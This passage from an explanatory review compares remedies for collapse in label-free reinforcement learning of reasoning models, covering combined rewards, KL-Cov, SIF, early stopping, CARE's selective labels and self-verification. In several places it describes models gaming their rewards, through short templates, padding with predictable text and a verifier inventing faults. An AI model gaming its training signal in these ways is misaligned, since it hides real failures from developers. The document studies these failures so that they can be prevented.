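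The two scores have very different scales. Suppose one response has an agreement score of 0.625 and a self-certainty of 12, and another has 0.375 and 14. Adding the scores would rank the second response well above the first, and agreement would have little effect. The method therefore computes a separate GRPO advantage from each score and averages the two. Updates also no longer stop when a group is unanimous, because its responses still differ in self-certainty.

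Combining the two rewards delayed collapse but did not prevent it. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% up to update 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260. The model had again converged on short templates, which can score high on both rewards if they all end in the same answer. Ding's marginal-entropy bonus had failed similarly because it blocked one shortcut but left another available.

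The full method adds a penalty called KL-Cov. For every token in the batch, it computes

(log p − average log p) · (A − average A)

where p is the token's probability and A the advantage of its response. The product is large when an already likely token belongs to a response with a high advantage, and strengthening such tokens lowers entropy the most. (It is also large when both factors are well below average.) The 2% of tokens with the highest values get a penalty for any change in their log-probability since sampling, in place of the usual clipping.

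The table shows how much of its peak GSM8K accuracy each model kept until the end of training.

| Model | Updates | Self-certainty alone | Both rewards with KL-Cov | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 80.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

The difference from self-certainty alone is large, but the baseline may be weaker than necessary. The 7B run used the same learning rate as the smaller models, and Zhao and colleagues had found that self-certainty training declines on a 7B model when the rate is too high. Each result also comes from a single run. The paper claims only that the method resists collapse over these training lengths.

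It is also unclear why KL-Cov works. Training stayed stable to update 280 with penalty weights from 0.0005 to 0.1. If a penalty a hundredth of the default size works as well, the penalty's strength may not explain the stability. KL-Cov also removes clipping from the selected tokens, and a run that removed the clipping without adding the penalty would separate the two effects.

### Comparing whole confidence profiles

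*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* still uses self-certainty, but doesn't average it over the whole response. Its method, SIF, sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and computes the average certainty in each of ten 100-token windows, spaced evenly over the sorted list. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, a response must beat at least six of the other seven, and at most two responses can do this.

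SIF ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens, which rules out the shortest templates. A model could still, in principle, pad its response with a long stretch of very predictable text. This would raise the averages in every window except the one with the least certain tokens, and eight windows are enough to win.

Several control runs on Qwen3-1.7B tested simpler explanations for SIF's stability. One gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty, and its accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. Others kept the ordinary self-certainty reward and discarded some responses at random. Accuracy ended at zero when 10% were discarded and at 15.1% when 40% were discarded. So neither 0/1 rewards nor smaller updates explain the stability. In another comparison, SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, while self-certainty with only the 550-token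 minimum fell from 69.2% to 65.2%.

The paper also gives an example in which the model trained on plain self-certainty works out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142, leaves 142 out of its list of divisors, and then checks the incomplete list repeatedly. Its self-certainty was 101.6 on this response, compared with 93.7 on a correct response from an earlier checkpoint. The model trained with SIF still answered correctly at the end of its run.

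On average over 12 benchmarks, SIF's final checkpoints scored higher than those trained with gold rewards for both Qwen models, by 3.1 and 1.5 points. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SIF scored 26.2%, below majority voting at 27.1% and gold rewards at 27.6%. Random rewards had also done well on Qwen and poorly on Llama, so a random-reward run would be a useful control. At the end of training, 73.3% of the responses SIF's filter kept were correct, only slightly more than the 71.1% of all responses that were correct.

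After 80 updates of SIF training on the test problems themselves, the average pass@8 of two 1.5B models across seven benchmarks rose by 4.8 and 3.9 points. This increase would be unlikely if entrenchment had eliminated correct minority answers on many problems, although gains on some problems could hide losses on others.

### Delay or prevention

The table compares the length of these tests with that of He and colleagues' longest voting run, which used no special remedy beyond well-chosen settings.

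| Method | Training set | Updates | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly updated teacher | DAPO-14k | about 300 | 307,000 | Stable |
| Votes and self-certainty | MATH | 240–260 | 212,000–229,000 | Collapse |
| The same with KL-Cov | MATH | 340 | 300,000 | 89–95% of peak left |
| SIF | MATH | 115 | 59,000 | Near peak |
| Votes with the most stable settings | DAPO-17k | about 1,000 | 512,000 | Collapse |

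All three stable runs ended well before the point at which ordinary voting failed under good settings. They outlasted the plain rewards in their own experiments, which is evidence that the methods delay failure but not that they prevent it. The combined reward without KL-Cov would have looked like a success if its run had stopped at update 200, so a short test can be misleading. SIF's test is the weakest in this respect because it used about as many responses as Zhao and colleagues' short run on self-certainty, which also finished successfully.

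### Stopping early

Shafayat and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of stopping training when accuracy on a small labelled set begins to fall. Few labels are needed because the collapse in accuracy is so large. If a developer labels 174 problems (1% of DAPO-17k) and samples one response to each, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 3.7 points. That is small enough to detect a fall to zero but too large to detect a slow decline of a point or two.

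The checks have to be frequent. In the agreement-only run of *Two is better than one*, accuracy disappeared between two checks 20 updates apart, so a developer would need saved checkpoints to go back to. With them, early stopping can compete with more complex methods. The agreement-only run had reached 75.0% on GSM8K at update 60, compared with 68.3% for the full method with KL-Cov at update 160 and 74.9% for gold rewards at the same point.

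But stopping early also gives up whatever the model could have learned later. Wang and colleagues, in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, try to use the best checkpoint of each run, so their results for voting show roughly what ideal early stopping could achieve. On three Qwen3 models, voting still scored 3.5 to 9.1 points below gold rewards. Early stopping also does nothing about wrong answers that become fixed before the peak, because average accuracy is still rising then.

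Shafayat and colleagues tried two other mitigations. One takes the pseudo-labels from a fixed earlier model. This is similar to the frozen teacher in Co-rewarding and has the same weakness, because the earlier model's wrong majority answers are never corrected. The other trains only on easier problems, where the majority answer is more often right, but this leaves out the hard problems for which label-free training would be most useful.

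### Buying some of the answers

The masking experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* kept training stable by removing every wrong vote, which required the correct answer to every problem. The paper's method, CARE, chooses some problems in each training batch and obtains correct answers only for those.

When Wang and colleagues supplied correct answers for a randomly chosen 20% of problems and used votes for the rest, accuracy was about the same as with votes alone, and training still collapsed. Training on only the labelled problems gave better results. The correct labels were evidently useful, but the wrong votes on other problems outweighed their benefit.

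To choose better, they measure how much a correct label would change the update. Their *corrective advantage gap* is the distance between the advantages that the vote gives to a group of responses and those that the answer key would give:

s = ‖A_key − A_vote‖

For eight responses about the divisors of 36, the gap depends on how many of the losing answers are correct:

| Responses | Gap |
|---|---|
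| The majority answer is nine (correct) | 0 |
| Five answer eight, three answer twelve | 2.8 |
| Five answer eight, two twelve, one nine | 4.9 |
| Five answer eight, three nine | 5.7 |

A label therefore helps most when the model can already find the correct answer but the vote penalizes it. In the second row, every response would get a reward of 0 under the key, so there would be no update. The label would only stop the model from training on a wrong vote, and dropping the problem does the same without a label. If the responses' gradients are equally long and unrelated, the cosine between the vote's update and the key's update is 1 − s²/(2G) whenever both are non-zero. This gives −0.49 for the third row and −1 for the fourth.

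The gap is unknown until someone supplies the answer, so CARE predicts it with two small classifiers. They learn from the answers supplied so far, using inputs that include the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the split of the votes. One estimates whether the majority is right. In the mathematics runs, CARE keeps the votes on the most reliable 10% to 25% of problems. It obtains answers for the 20% with the largest predicted gaps among the others, and leaves the rest, more than half of each batch, out of the update.

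The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on DAPO-17k.

| Model | Votes | Votes and 20% random labels | CARE with 20% labels | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE recovered most of the performance difference between vote-based and gold rewards on three of the four models, and a little over half on the 4B model. With a budget of 40%, it matched gold rewards on the 1.7B model.

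CARE may save fewer labels than these percentages suggest. The budget applies to each batch, and the runs passed through the 17,398 problems twice, so a 20% budget allows about 7,000 label requests. If CARE never requested the same answer twice, it would get answers to 40% of the problems with the 20% budget and 80% with the 40% budget. Training on gold rewards needs only one answer per problem, even if the problem is repeated.

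On logic puzzles, the 1.7B model's votes were so unreliable that Wang and colleagues set the share of votes to zero. CARE then trained only on bought answers and scored 21.0%, matching gold rewards. This result supports choosing labels carefully, but the training no longer used any internal reward. The mathematics runs, like the other tests of remedies, were shorter than He and colleagues' longest voting run.

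### Self-verification

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. In Countdown, a model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression requires a search, but one short calculation is enough to check it. He and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with self-verification and present the result as preliminary evidence that rewards based on this asymmetry can overcome the limits of confidence-based rewards.

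The paper's description leaves it unclear whether the reward came from the model's own verdict or from the task's scoring program. If the program supplied the reward, the experiment is ordinary training with an outside checker and gives no evidence that a model can correct its own errors. If the model supplied it, the result is more interesting, because the model's judgement would have stayed reliable during training. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks where the model checks answers reliably, and for Countdown a program can do the same check with very little computation.

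### What developers of released models report

Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model that judges its own work on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. The model compares pairs of its responses against written criteria, and the preferred responses earn higher rewards. To keep the judge accurate, Moonshot continually updates it with responses to other prompts whose answers a program can check, so its standard comes partly from outside the model.

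DeepSeek's report on DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) deals with mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored. It also trained a second model to check whether the faults the verifier reports are real, since a verifier could otherwise earn a good score by inventing faults in a bad proof. The proof-writing model then assesses its own proofs and earns rewards for their quality and for the accuracy of its assessment. A model that confidently praises a faulty proof therefore loses reward, whereas it could gain reward if trained on self-certainty.

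Later rounds labelled new proofs automatically by running the verifier and the second check many times and seeing whether the results agreed. This resembles a majority vote, but the verifier and the second check had been trained on expert scores rather than only on their own earlier answers. Neither company's report describes training a released model on confidence or voting rewards alone.
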